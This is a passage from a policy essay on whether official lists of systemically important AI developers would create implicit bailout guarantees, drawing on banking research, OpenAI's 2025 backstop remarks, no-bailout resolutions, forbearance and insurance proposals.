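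Friar was describing an explicit guarantee, which would legally oblige the government to repay lenders if the borrower could not. If such a guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of chip debt from 8% to 5%, the borrower would save $3 billion a year and taxpayers would bear the risk of default. An implicit guarantee can give a company part of that saving without a vote in Congress.

She withdrew the remark that night, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI does "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that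 there would be no federal bailout of AI. Unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

OpenAI had nonetheless asked for other help nine days before the interview. In a letter to the White House, it proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, server makers and parts for the electrical grid. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it argued that this would "lower the effective cost of capital" and draw in private money. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, to counter China's dominance in materials such as copper and electrical steel. OpenAI called this support "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" (quoted by PYMNTS). The distinction is real, but OpenAI had not always kept to it. PYMNTS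 also reports that a September 2025 white paper recommended federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American chips, which is close to what Friar described.

Warren thought the denials left a gap because Altman had refused guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but not for the industry, and OpenAI would benefit heavily from industry-wide guarantees. In an earlier letter to the White House, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she suspected OpenAI of "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government" and the wider economy, so that officials would have no choice but to help. She asked whether anyone in the administration had planned an "explicit or implicit backstop". Sacks had not replied to that letter by late January.

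Warren's main evidence was the size of OpenAI's contracts. The company had committed to spend about 1.4 trillion dollars over eight years, while its own forecasts implied revenue of 1.1 trillion from 2028 to 2033. She put the shortfall at up to 300 billion. Her estimate leaves out the 90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027, but it also treats all revenue as available for these contracts. The contracts don't show what OpenAI intended, since a company that simply expected enormous demand would sign them too. The motive matters less to a lender judging whether the government would step in, because a default would do the same damage either way.

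Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejected the comparison with banks. He wrote that the technology industry has no "too big to fail" and that failure is one of Silicon Valley's defining features. This describes start-ups funded by shareholders who know they may lose everything, but it fits less well once the industry borrows from banks, insurers and pension funds.

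### Government stakes in AI companies

In 2026 the debate shifted from guarantees to government ownership. In June, President Trump said the federal government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5% of the company. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

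*Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump, in an interview with TIME on 28 September, ruled out nationalizing the leading laboratories but answered "I might" when asked about buying shares. He pointed to the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which he said had made about $60 billion.

Supporters want the public to share in the profits from AI, but Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict of interest a government would have in regulating a company it partly owned. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that stakes would concentrate power in Washington. The columnist Jim Hightower connects the wealth fund to a later bailout (Hightower, *AI Billionaires Want You to Save Them When They Need a Bailout*, 2026).

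Research on banks gives Hightower's worry some support. Moenninghoff and colleagues assumed that investors already expect a government to save a bank it owns, and found that these banks gained less from being named systemically important. A government stake in an AI developer could likewise lead investors to expect a rescue before any list appeared, so the list would add less to that expectation.

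It is unclear how much a government stake would raise the odds of a rescue. If a company were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, which is a lot for a government to lose but small beside the economic damage that usually prompts a rescue. The US government had no stake in AIG before rescuing it. A stake might matter more for the form of the rescue. Shareholders rank behind lenders, so a rescue that only repaid lenders would leave the government's shares worthless, and officials might prefer terms that protected shareholders too. Donated shares also bring the company no cash, so they would not make it less likely to fail.

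### Promises not to rescue

On 29 October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, introduced a resolution against rescuing AI companies. The resolution (Casar, 2026) opposes emergency Federal Reserve loans, direct capital injections and debt guarantees for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms that get into trouble by lending to them. Under it, AI companies would wind down or reorganize in ordinary bankruptcy, and the government would instead support workers and others harmed by a crash.

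*'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026) counted 13 Democratic backers of the resolution. Five days later the Democrats won control of Congress, and Waters is expected to chair the committee that oversees finance. But the resolution expresses only "the sense of the House", so passing it would not remove any of the powers it names.

Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, followed in November with an article in the Wall Street Journal (Schiff, *No AI company is too big to fail*, 2026). He wrote that AI would attract nearly $1 trillion of investment in 2026, much of it through complicated structures that hide who would bear the losses. Large technology companies used to pay for data centers from their profits, but now they borrow while their spare cash shrinks. Smaller companies borrow against their chips and the rent they hope to collect. Schiff noted that AI shares had lost $500 billion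 in the first six days of a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. He thought investors might be assuming a rescue like the one in 2008, and wanted Congress to tell them otherwise while they could still reduce their debts. He planned to introduce a Senate resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

The Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies, had already published a longer case against bailouts, Matthew Scherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Scherer sees the AI boom as a speculative bubble and wants policymakers to prepare now for the bailout demands that will come if it bursts. In *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it*, he and a co-author also call for stronger financial safeguards and more transparency, and accuse regulators of inflating the bubble further.

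On a call with The Capitol Forum, he compared AI to the American railroads of the 1870s, which transformed transport but still caused a long depression because investors had built too much track too quickly. The comparison weakens one argument for a rescue, because track remains in the ground when its owner goes bankrupt, and a data center or a trained model can also survive its owner if someone is willing to pay to run it.

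Opposition to bailouts extends beyond the left. Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urged Republicans to oppose them too, on free-market grounds. But at least one Democrat, Senator Ron Wyden, has left room for a rescue with conditions. He told Quartz in 2025 that he was "not signing off" until vigorous oversight was in place.

Lenders have good reason to discount all these promises. Schiff recalls that both parties approved the 2008 rescue in the middle of the crisis, despite their reluctance. Casar's resolution argues for acting early by warning that an AI crash could be as serious as that one, but a government is most likely to break its word in such a crash. PERI's *No More Bailouts* proposes a firmer commitment, a law from Congress requiring failing AI firms and their creditors to go through bankruptcy without public support. Stern's objection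 to bans on bank rescues applies here too, because a later Congress can repeal the law.

Stern assumed that officials fear the anger of people who lose money in a failure, but the politics may have changed since he wrote. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, argue that the Obama administration suffered for years from the belief that it had saved the bankers and abandoned everyone else. Officials who remember this may fear a rescue more than a failure. Many voters distrust AI companies, and a failed AI developer, unlike a failed bank, does not directly threaten ordinary people's savings.

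Letting developers go bankrupt while helping everyone else could also make the promise not to rescue developers easier to keep. If workers and pension savers have some protection, a developer's failure does less harm. Resolution plans were supposed to work for banks for the same reason. The government might then be most tempted to rescue developers indirectly, by saving banks or insurers that have lent too much to data centers. The developer's own lenders could still lose money. In 2023 the US government protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, many of them technology companies, without promising anything to those companies' creditors.

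### What market prices can show

AI companies' borrowing has grown quickly. Sarah Myers West, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Senate in June 2026 that large technology companies had issued 121 billion dollars of new debt in 2025 (West, 2026). She said the bank Morgan Stanley expected AI-related debt issues to exceed 500 billion dollars in 2026. She also reported that more investors were buying credit default swaps to protect themselves against losses on AI.

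Investors who were certain of a full rescue would have no reason to insure against default, so this demand suggests that they aren't certain, though they may still think a rescue is possible. As with banks, the price alone can't separate the chance of default from the chance of rescue. Suppose lenders would lose half their money in a default, and insurance costs 150 basis points a year. That price fits a 3% annual chance of default with no hope of rescue, but it also fits a 5% chance of default with a 40% chance that the government would then repay lenders in full.

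For banks, researchers can estimate the chance of default separately from the chance of a rescue, using share prices and long records of failures. They have much less evidence for AI developers, whose business is new and whose losses may or may not turn into profits. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors the executive branch, reports that the rating agency Fitch named an AI market correction as one of the main short-term risks to financial markets in the third quarter of 2026. That warning is evidence about the chance of trouble, but not about who would pay for it.

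A study that looked only at a developer's own bonds could also miss much of the benefit of an expected rescue, because the developer's partners may have done most of the borrowing. In her January letter, Warren cited a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost 100 billion dollars to build data centers for it, while OpenAI itself showed comparatively little debt. If lenders expect a government to keep OpenAI alive, much of the benefit should appear in the borrowing costs of partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which depend on OpenAI to pay its bills.

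Researchers might be able to use the events of November 2025 to test whether investors expect a rescue. If investors took Friar's remark seriously, the cost of insuring the partners' debt should have fallen after her interview and risen after the denials. But the denials came within about a day, so the two effects might largely cancel, and other news about AI spending would affect the same prices. To get a clear result, researchers would need to compare the partners with companies that had borrowed for AI but had little to do with OpenAI.

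High share values are weak evidence that investors expect a rescue. Casar's resolution puts the combined value of ten or fewer large AI-related companies at more than 27 trillion dollars, over 80% of US GDP. Investors who believe in AI's future profits would pay such prices even if they expected no bailout. Suppose a developer has an even chance of being worth 2 trillion dollars or nothing. Its shares are worth a trillion today, even if everyone is sure that the government would let it fail. Now suppose that it owes 50 billion, and that lenders charge it half a percentage point less interest because they hope for a rescue. It saves 250 million a year, which is worth about 2.5 billion if investors discount future savings at 10% a year. That would add 0.25% to the value of its shares, which is far too little to notice.

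A rescue that spared shareholders would be worth much more to them, but the bank rescues of 2023 give little reason to expect one. The main link between valuations and rescues is probably that high valuations make a rescue more likely. When an industry makes up so much of the stock market, a crash hurts pension savers and reduces spending, which gives a government a reason to intervene that it would not otherwise have.

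### Who would suffer if a developer failed

If an AI developer failed, companies that have lent to it or built for it would lose money, and customers would lose a service. A government's temptation to rescue the developer depends on both kinds of damage.

West lists OpenAI contracts worth $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave. Many of these suppliers have similar arrangements with one another, so a default could spread, as the failure of Lehman Brothers did. But most of the contracts are for future services, so a supplier that lost OpenAI as a customer would still have its data centers and could rent them to someone else if demand remained strong. The loss would be much larger if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had fallen everywhere. Several developers might then fail together, as in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model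 of banks that are too many to fail.

Dependence on the services themselves is harder to measure. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) ranked the features of AI that could make financial crises worse. They wrote their paper, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. They ranked the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first. Concentration came second, because a small number of providers can become single points of failure. They also worry that firms using similar models will make the same mistakes at the same time.

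The danger could also begin outside finance. If an AI system running an energy grid or a telephone network failed, payments and trading could stop within hours. Financial supervisors could do little to prevent this because they have no authority over the main developers. Cecchetti and colleagues propose that AI providers should bear an appropriate share of the risk, and that central banks should adjust how they lend to banks in a crisis. They warn that if regulators fail to keep up, authorities may have to intervene more often. Those interventions might rescue banks hit by an AI failure without giving the AI provider anything.

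Adoption figures don't show how many companies depend on AI. In 2024, 13% of EU companies outside finance reported using some form of AI, up from 8% a year earlier, with more than 25% in Denmark and Sweden and less than 4% in Greece and Hungary. Use has grown since, but a company that uses a chatbot to summarize meetings can switch to a rival or do without, while a bank that has rebuilt its fraud checks around one model may need months to replace it. A government deciding whether to save a developer would need to know how many of the developer's customers are like the bank.

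Any one developer may also not be indispensable, because several companies sell models of similar ability. If one failed, its customers could often switch to a rival, provided the rivals had enough computing power to serve them. In Nosal and Ordoñez's model, a government can let the first bank fail because healthy competitors can take over its business. By the same reasoning, a government would find it easier to let a single AI developer fail than the whole industry.

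### A label that restricted a developer

The US government has already given one AI developer an official label that did not signal protection. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted that the military not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, accusing the government of violating its constitutional rights.

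Courts have ruled differently on the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

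This label concerned the danger of relying on Anthropic, and such a label tends to send customers elsewhere. A lender would have been wrong to read it as a hint of rescue. It resembles the AI Act's category for dangerous models more than it resembles the bank lists, but it arose from a dispute over contract terms and applied to a company instead of a model.

But the label doesn't show that the government would let Anthropic fail. Three days after the appeals ruling, Trump told TIME that he might take a stake in AI companies including Anthropic. The dispute began because the government wanted access to the company's models on wider terms, according to a story republished by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). Schiff, who would later write that no AI company is too big to fail, told The Verge that trying to "kill" Anthropic would set back America's leadership in AI (the interview also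 appears on techyes). He was objecting to an attack on the company, which is consistent with opposing a rescue. Still, an official who wanted to save a bankrupt developer could use the same argument.

The designation is also weak evidence of how much the Pentagon depends on Anthropic. A government can shut out a supplier whether or not it has a substitute ready, although doing so without one is much more disruptive. The time that military users need to replace Anthropic's models, and the exceptions they ask for in the meantime, would be better evidence of dependence.

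## Whether the banking result would carry over to an AI list

Official naming doesn't create a guarantee by itself. A place on the Financial Stability Board's list of banks may give lenders a reason to worry less, but the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk gave customers a reason to leave. Naming a firm creates a guarantee only if five conditions all hold: people learn something new from the listing, the firm's failure would hurt outsiders quickly, someone has the power and the money to rescue it, there is no orderly alternative, and somebody behaves differently because they expect a rescue.

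The table applies these conditions to two kinds of AI list. The EU AI Act singles out models because they are very capable. A list built like the ones for banks' technology suppliers would name developers because other organizations depend on them.

| Condition | List of capable models | List of developers that others depend on |
|---|---|---|
| The name is news | Rarely | Often, for lesser-known developers |
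| Failure hurts outsiders quickly | Yes, if a regulator withdraws a widely used model | Yes if the service stops, less so in a bankruptcy |
| Someone can rescue it | Money alone can't repair a model | A government could pay the bills |
| No orderly alternative | Customers may have an older version or a rival | Bankruptcy law exists, but nobody has tried it on a large developer |
| Someone behaves differently | Perhaps regulators and customers | Perhaps lenders and managers too |

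These are judgements, and some of them are close.

### What lenders would learn from a name

A list of capable models would contain few surprises, because developers advertise their strongest models and outsiders can estimate how much computing went into them. Lenders would mainly learn that regulators consider a model dangerous enough to need extra rules, which is a reason to expect costs.

Investors could learn more from a list based on dependence, because outsiders can't easily see how many hospitals or payment systems would stop without a particular model. As with banks, the borderline names would surprise investors most. Few would change their minds about OpenAI, but more might do so about a small developer whose model turned out to run most of a country's tax software.

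Investors would probably learn some of this news before publication. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) allows around six months between the regulators' recommendation and the final decision, and the Treasury must consult the supplier in the meantime. A study of share prices on the day of publication could miss much of the reaction, as studies of the first G-SIB list may have done.

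Being named on an official list is worth more to a riskier borrower. Suppose it raises lenders' estimate of the chance of a rescue by 10 percentage points. For a bank with a 2% yearly chance of distress and a 40% loss for lenders, this would lower the interest rate by 0.08 percentage points. For a hypothetical developer with a 5% chance of default and a 50% loss, it would lower the rate by 0.25 points, saving $125 million a year on $50 billion of debt. The developer would save about three times as much per dollar borrowed because it is more likely to default and its lenders would lose more if it did. But banks typically owe many times their capital, while young technology companies rely more on shareholders, so the total effect could still be smaller for the developer.

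### How fast a failure would hurt

Depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, which is why governments have rescued banks over a weekend. An AI developer's customers have little money at stake with it. A bankrupt developer can keep its servers running while a court looks for a buyer, if someone pays for the electricity and the chips. A government would then have weeks to decide whether to rescue the developer, and less excuse for improvising.

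A technical failure or an order to withdraw a model can immediately interrupt the service. Customers may be able to go back to an earlier version, unless it has the same flaw. How much harm they suffer depends on how quickly they can switch.

The danger may also come more from the whole industry than from any one company. *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming "too big to fail"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, raised the question because of the scale of AI investment. If lenders expect help only when the whole industry collapses, lenders to unlisted developers can hope for it too, and an official list adds little to the implicit guarantee.

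### Rescuing a company and repairing a model

Mehta, who proposed the label "systemically important AI institution", lists several limits to the comparison with banking. One that bears directly on rescues is that AI has no equivalent of a central bank, which acts as lender of last resort when banks run short of cash.

A harmful model that has already spread is a different problem from a developer that has run out of money. To repair the model, engineers have to find the copies, work out what went wrong, and retrain or replace it, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take. A government rescues a bank to keep it open, but keeping a harmful model running may make the damage worse.

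If a developer's only problem is that it can't pay its debts, a government can lend to it, buy its shares or order years of services in advance. This would usually take longer than a central bank loan, because a legislature may have to approve the money. A developer can also be unable to pay its debts while its model is causing harm. Its engineers know the model best, so the government would have a reason to keep the company in business until they had repaired the model. The government could do that while letting the shareholders lose everything.

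Mehta also argues that no market constantly reprices a laboratory's risk. That has become less true since Mehta wrote, because Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Investors could now react within minutes if Anthropic were put on an official list. But a share price reflects only the losses that shareholders expect to bear, and most of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

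The lack of market discipline also weakens one objection to guarantees. An expected rescue makes banks riskier partly because their lenders stop monitoring them. If lenders never checked a developer's safety practices, a guarantee can't make them stop. It could still lower the developer's interest costs and let it grow faster.

### Whether anyone would behave differently

The evidence from banks gives only limited support for this condition. Named banks became more cautious on the whole after 2011, although the rules may have hidden some extra risk-taking. But before the reforms, banks were willing to pay more for mergers that could make them too big to fail, according to research that Ebner and Westhoff cite. An AI developer might seek the same status by selling its services cheaply to hospitals and ministries, and regulators would find it hard to distinguish this from ordinary competition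 for customers.

Customers may matter more for AI than they did for banks. A hospital whose AI developer is on an official list might stop paying for a backup because it assumes the government will keep the service running. It would then depend more on the developer, which would give the government a stronger reason to intervene. No bank study measured an effect like this.

### Three guarantees that a list could create

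The bank studies mainly cover rescues of investors, in which a government protects lenders and sometimes shareholders from losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives two conditions for expecting this kind of help in AI. A catastrophe must be large enough to force an emergency response, and officials must consider the industry important enough to support afterwards. Trout thinks the risks experts warn about meet the first condition until someone can rule more of them out, and that the second is becoming more likely to be met. Neither condition requires a list, but a list based on dependence would be official evidence for the second.

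Trout also points out that governments can help without a bailout. A government that contains an accident and supports the victims at its own expense pays costs that the developer should have borne. Cheap loans or new contracts that help the industry recover are also subsidies. Trout's first look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested that such help was quite limited, although the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency services and funds.

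Forbearance is a different kind of guarantee, in which a regulator finds that a developer has broken a rule but doesn't withdraw the model because too many users depend on it. This requires no public money or legislative vote, so outsiders may never learn of it. The developer's lenders gain only indirectly, because the company keeps its revenue. The closest banking example in the evidence so far is Swiss supervisors' leniency towards Credit Suisse years before it collapsed.

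A list could also bring political protection. Officials who regard a company as a national asset might shield it from lawsuits, foreign regulators or competitors, or give it contracts it would not otherwise win. This protection can disappear when the government changes its mind. Mehta warns that a powerful regulator could also use its power against companies, for example by making laboratories cooperate with intelligence services or punishing those that fall out of favor. Mehta would therefore let companies challenge their designation in court, and would have the scheme expire unless the legislature renewed it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that these safeguards matter, because a government that considers a company essential has more reason to want control over it.

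Which guarantee a company can count on depends on what goes wrong. Trout argues that a bailout becomes less likely if an accident turns the public and regulators against the industry. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American nuclear companies faced a backlash that severely hurt their profits. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. An AI developer that caused a disaster might get similar treatment, with no rescue for its investors and no leniency from its regulator. If a developer instead failed because a stock market boom ended, officials would have less reason to punish it and might be more willing to help.

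### A worked example of forbearance

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is considering whether to break a safety rule, and would lose $2 billion if the regulator found out and withdrew the model. At first, the regulator detects 20% of breaches and withdraws the model in half of those cases. A new law then introduces closer supervision and a public list of models that many organizations depend on. The supervision raises detection to 50%, but the list makes the regulator more reluctant to act, so it withdraws the model in only 30% of the cases it detects.

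| | Chance of detection | Chance of withdrawal after detection | Expected cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 20% | 50% | $200 million |
| With closer supervision only | 50% | 50% | $500 million |
| With closer supervision and listing | 50% | 30% | $300 million |

Supervision alone would have added $300 million to the expected cost of a breach. With the list, it adds only $100 million, so listing offsets two-thirds of the added deterrence. The developer still has more reason to obey than before the law. Listing would cancel the whole gain only if the chance of withdrawal fell to 20%.

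The effect on safety depends on how much the developer gains by breaking the rule. If skipping a required test saves $100 million, the developer runs the test in all three cases. If skipping it saves $350 million, the developer runs the test when it faces only closer supervision, but skips it once the regulator has also listed the model.

Fines can restore part of the deterrence, because a regulator can fine a company without interrupting its customers' service. Suppose the regulator fines the developer $500 million whenever it detects a breach but leaves the model in use. The expected cost of a breach is then $250 million before the law, $625 million with closer supervision, and $475 million with supervision and listing. With listing, 60% of the deterrence added by closer supervision remains, and the developer no longer gains by skipping the $350 million test. The AI Act limits fines to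 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, so only a company with revenue of about $17 billion or more could face a fine that large.

The weakest assumption in the example is that listing makes withdrawal less likely. Dependence on a model could make a regulator hesitate even without a list. But an official finding that thousands of organizations rely on a model would help the developer argue in court that withdrawing it was disproportionate, and customers who took the label for approval might come to rely on the model more. If the list came with stronger powers and better information, however, the regulator might withdraw models more readily.

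Governments have so far shown some willingness to act. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a disputed "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone because it could not reliably tell who was foreign (Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026). It called the action disproportionate (Stan, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

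The US order is evidence against automatic forbearance, but it came only three days after Fable 5's public launch (Digital Journal, *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order*, 2026). Few customers can have rebuilt their work around the model in that time. It would be stronger evidence if a government withdrew a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year.

The European Commission has so far threatened more action than it has taken. A Commission spokesman, asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Developers will judge the credibility of that threat partly by how many Europeans a withdrawal would inconvenience.

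### Publishing the criteria but not the names

A regulator could publish its criteria, tell each company privately that it meets them, and keep the names secret. The Philippine central bank does this with its systemically important banks, which must still hold extra capital. According to the Manila Bulletin's *BSP will not release list of too big to fail banks* (2022), the central bank fears that the public would take a list as an endorsement. Three successive governors reviewed the policy and kept it.

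The newspaper also named the country's main banking groups in the same article, so readers could make a good guess at which banks were on the list. The Manila Bulletin's *BSP identifies 11 'too big to fail' banks* (2025) reports that the central bank's governor later disclosed that there were 11 such banks and said that watching them was like looking at the whole banking system. A secret list of leading AI developers would be at least as easy to guess.

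The United States has a precedent outside banking. In a national security memorandum, the White House (2024) ordered officials to identify "systemically important entities", organizations that control infrastructure whose "disruption or malfunction" could cause cascading harm across the country. That wording could cover both an AI service that stops and one that malfunctions. According to *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, work on the list had begun.

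The memorandum keeps the names secret from the public, but it directs officials to use the list when deciding who should get information about risks and "other operational resources". A company that knows it is on this list has a firmer reason to expect some help than a G-SIB does, because being on the G-SIB list comes with no promise of any. The help is practical and does not include money for investors. It is still a form of support, and keeping the list secret hides it from lenders without removing it.

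Australia goes further and withholds the names on its list for national security. By November 2024 it had declared more than 200 "systems of national significance", including some that store or process data, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protecting Australia's critical infrastructure* (2024). The government can require their owners to plan for cyberattacks, hold exercises and look for weaknesses. Lawyers Weekly's *National security laws activated to bolster critical infrastructure protection* explains that the law also forbids sharing a declaration publicly. A government can therefore impose duties on the owners of hundreds of systems without publishing the systems' names, but Australia's secrecy was not meant to prevent moral hazard, and this example doesn't show that it would.

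A list of AI developers would be harder to keep secret. A company with traded shares might have to tell investors about expensive new duties, and the leaked bank list of 2009 shows how much newspapers want such names. Secrecy would also deprive customers of a warning that they all depend on the same supplier, and it would prevent outsiders from checking whether the regulator had applied its criteria fairly. Most importantly, secrecy would not reduce forbearance, because the regulator would still know which developers were on the list.

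Britain publishes the names of critical suppliers but limits how they can use the label. The FCA's *Critical Third Parties sourcebook* (2025) lets them mention their designation but forbids them to suggest that they have any official endorsement, or that customers are better off with them than with a supplier that isn't on the list. The rule would be easy to copy for AI, but it governs only what suppliers say.

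### Laws against bailouts

A later Congress could repeal a law against AI bailouts, and bailouts are also hard to define. Even if the law banned loans to insolvent developers, the government could keep a developer solvent by paying $5 billion in advance for services it would normally buy over five years. A law strict enough to prevent this might also block ordinary government purchases.

Some help is also worth allowing, because a complete ban on helping developers could keep officials from stopping the spread of a harmful model. A better law would allow spending on containment and on victims, and require the government to recover the cost from the company. It still would not prevent forbearance, since a regulator who declines to act spends nothing.

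### Plans for shutting down or handing over a model

Governments will find it easier to let a developer fail, or to withdraw its model, if customers can manage without the model. The resolution plans known as living wills raised large US banks' funding costs, which suggests that such plans can reduce an expected subsidy.

AI would need two plans, one for safely switching off a dangerous model and another for keeping a harmless one available after its developer had run out of money. To keep the model running, someone would need its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the software that runs it, access to enough chips, and engineers who understand it. The second plan would also have to say who could receive the weights, because every extra copy increases the risk of theft.

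*PS16/24* (2024), from the Bank of England, sets out Britain's rules for critical suppliers, which are a partial precedent. Suppliers must regularly test how well they would cope with disruption and must plan for ending their services, according to a summary by the compliance firm FinregE. They must also assess themselves in writing within three months of designation and every year after. An AI developer could be tested in a similar way by moving a tenth of its business customers to another model for a day and recording what broke.

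A test like this might show that rivals lack the computing power to serve a failed developer's customers. Suppose the failed developer handled 30% of the market, and the rivals handling the other 70% already use 85% of their capacity. Their spare capacity equals about 12% of the market, enough for only about two-fifths of the failed developer's customers. Serving the rest would require the failed developer's own chips. A plan to guarantee access to its data centers may therefore matter more than a plan to find a willing buyer.

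The main objection is that officials may not follow the plan. Switzerland had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse but chose a different option. An AI plan could also go out of date in months, and realistic tests would cause some of the disruption they are meant to prevent. Even so, a regulator that has seen customers switch successfully has less reason to fear withdrawing the model. In the worked example, if this brought the chance of withdrawal back to 50%, the expected cost of a breach would return to $500 million.

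### Making suppliers easier to replace

Regulators could also place duties on customers. In West Hawaii Today's *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario*, the law professor Kevin Frazier proposed that public services keep ways of working without AI in emergencies, so that the government does not depend too heavily on any one model. He called for more competition among laboratories as well. A regulator could also require critical customers to show how long they would need to change suppliers, and to shorten that time if it was too long.

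This remedy addresses the cause of both investor rescues and forbearance by reducing the harm that a failure or withdrawal would do. It is also expensive, because a hospital would have to pay for a second supplier and train staff to work without either supplier. Most of the benefit would go to other people, so hospitals would be tempted to document a backup without doing much to make it work.

A second supplier also helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Mehta lists ways laboratories' risks are connected, such as shared cloud providers, overlapping training data and models built on the same base. The same jailbreak might work on several companies' models. Regulators would need to check these connections before counting a rival as a replacement, and Mehta accepts that the necessary measurements do not yet exist.

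### Charging the named firms

If a list gives companies a valuable guarantee, the government could make them pay for it. The hypothetical developer that saves $125 million a year in interest could pay an equal yearly charge. This would remove its advantage over rivals not on the list but would not make a rescue less likely. A bank's capital surcharge also makes a rescue less likely, because the extra capital stays in the bank to absorb losses.

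The charge would be difficult to set because estimates of the guarantee for banks still range from nothing to several percentage points after decades of research, and AI developers have a much shorter record. A flat charge would give a developer no reason to be careful, and one based on size could encourage it to look smaller on the day of measurement, as some banks do. A company that had paid for years, and its lenders, might also feel entitled to a rescue.

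Trout would require leading developers to buy catastrophe insurance, ideally from a mutual insurer they own together. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the proposal rests on a detailed precedent from nuclear power. The mutual insurer for American nuclear plants covers only members of an industry safety body. That body inspects their plants, and the results affect their premiums. The operators know one company's accident can ruin them all, so they have a reason to watch one another. A charge of this kind could reduce risk as well as raise money.

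Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, far less than the worst accidents might cost. A mutual with only a few members could also struggle if one flaw affected all their models. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that US law caps nuclear companies' liability at the insurance available to the industry, so an accident could do more damage than victims can be compensated for. If AI developers obtained a similar cap in return for joining a mutual, they would have an explicit guarantee instead of an implicit one.

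The timing of the charge matters too. Since 1975, US law has required nuclear operators to share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they pay only after it happens. Trout notes that this did not lead them to set up a mutual insurer or an effective safety body. They did so only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance.
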